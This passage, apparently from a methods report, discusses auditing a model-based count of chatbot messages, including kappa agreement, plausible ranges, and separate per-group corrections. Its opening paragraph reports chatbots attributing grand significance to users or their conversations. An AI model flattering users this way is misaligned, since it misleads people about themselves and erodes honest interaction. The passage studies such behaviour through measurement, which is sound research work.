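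An audit could substantially change a published count. Gemini 3 Flash flagged 75,450 messages in which a chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation. In the 560-message check, the human majority confirmed 4 of the 13 messages it had flagged. If that share held throughout the logs, about 23,000 of the flagged messages would be correct. Thirteen messages are too few for a firm correction, and the plausible range is about 10,000 to 43,000, not counting any messages the model missed.

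The three raters agreed poorly on this code (kappa 0.167), and they never all judged the same message to fit it. A larger sample would narrow the range but would not make the code clearer, so the codebook needs a sharper definition before anyone can correct the count.

A study that compares groups should estimate the correction separately for each group. If a model overrates depression by 0.3 points before treatment and by 0.1 points afterwards, it makes the treatment look 0.2 points more effective than it was. One average correction of 0.2 points would shift both scores equally and leave that error in place. The audit therefore needs enough cases from each group, which researchers have to plan for before they draw the sample.
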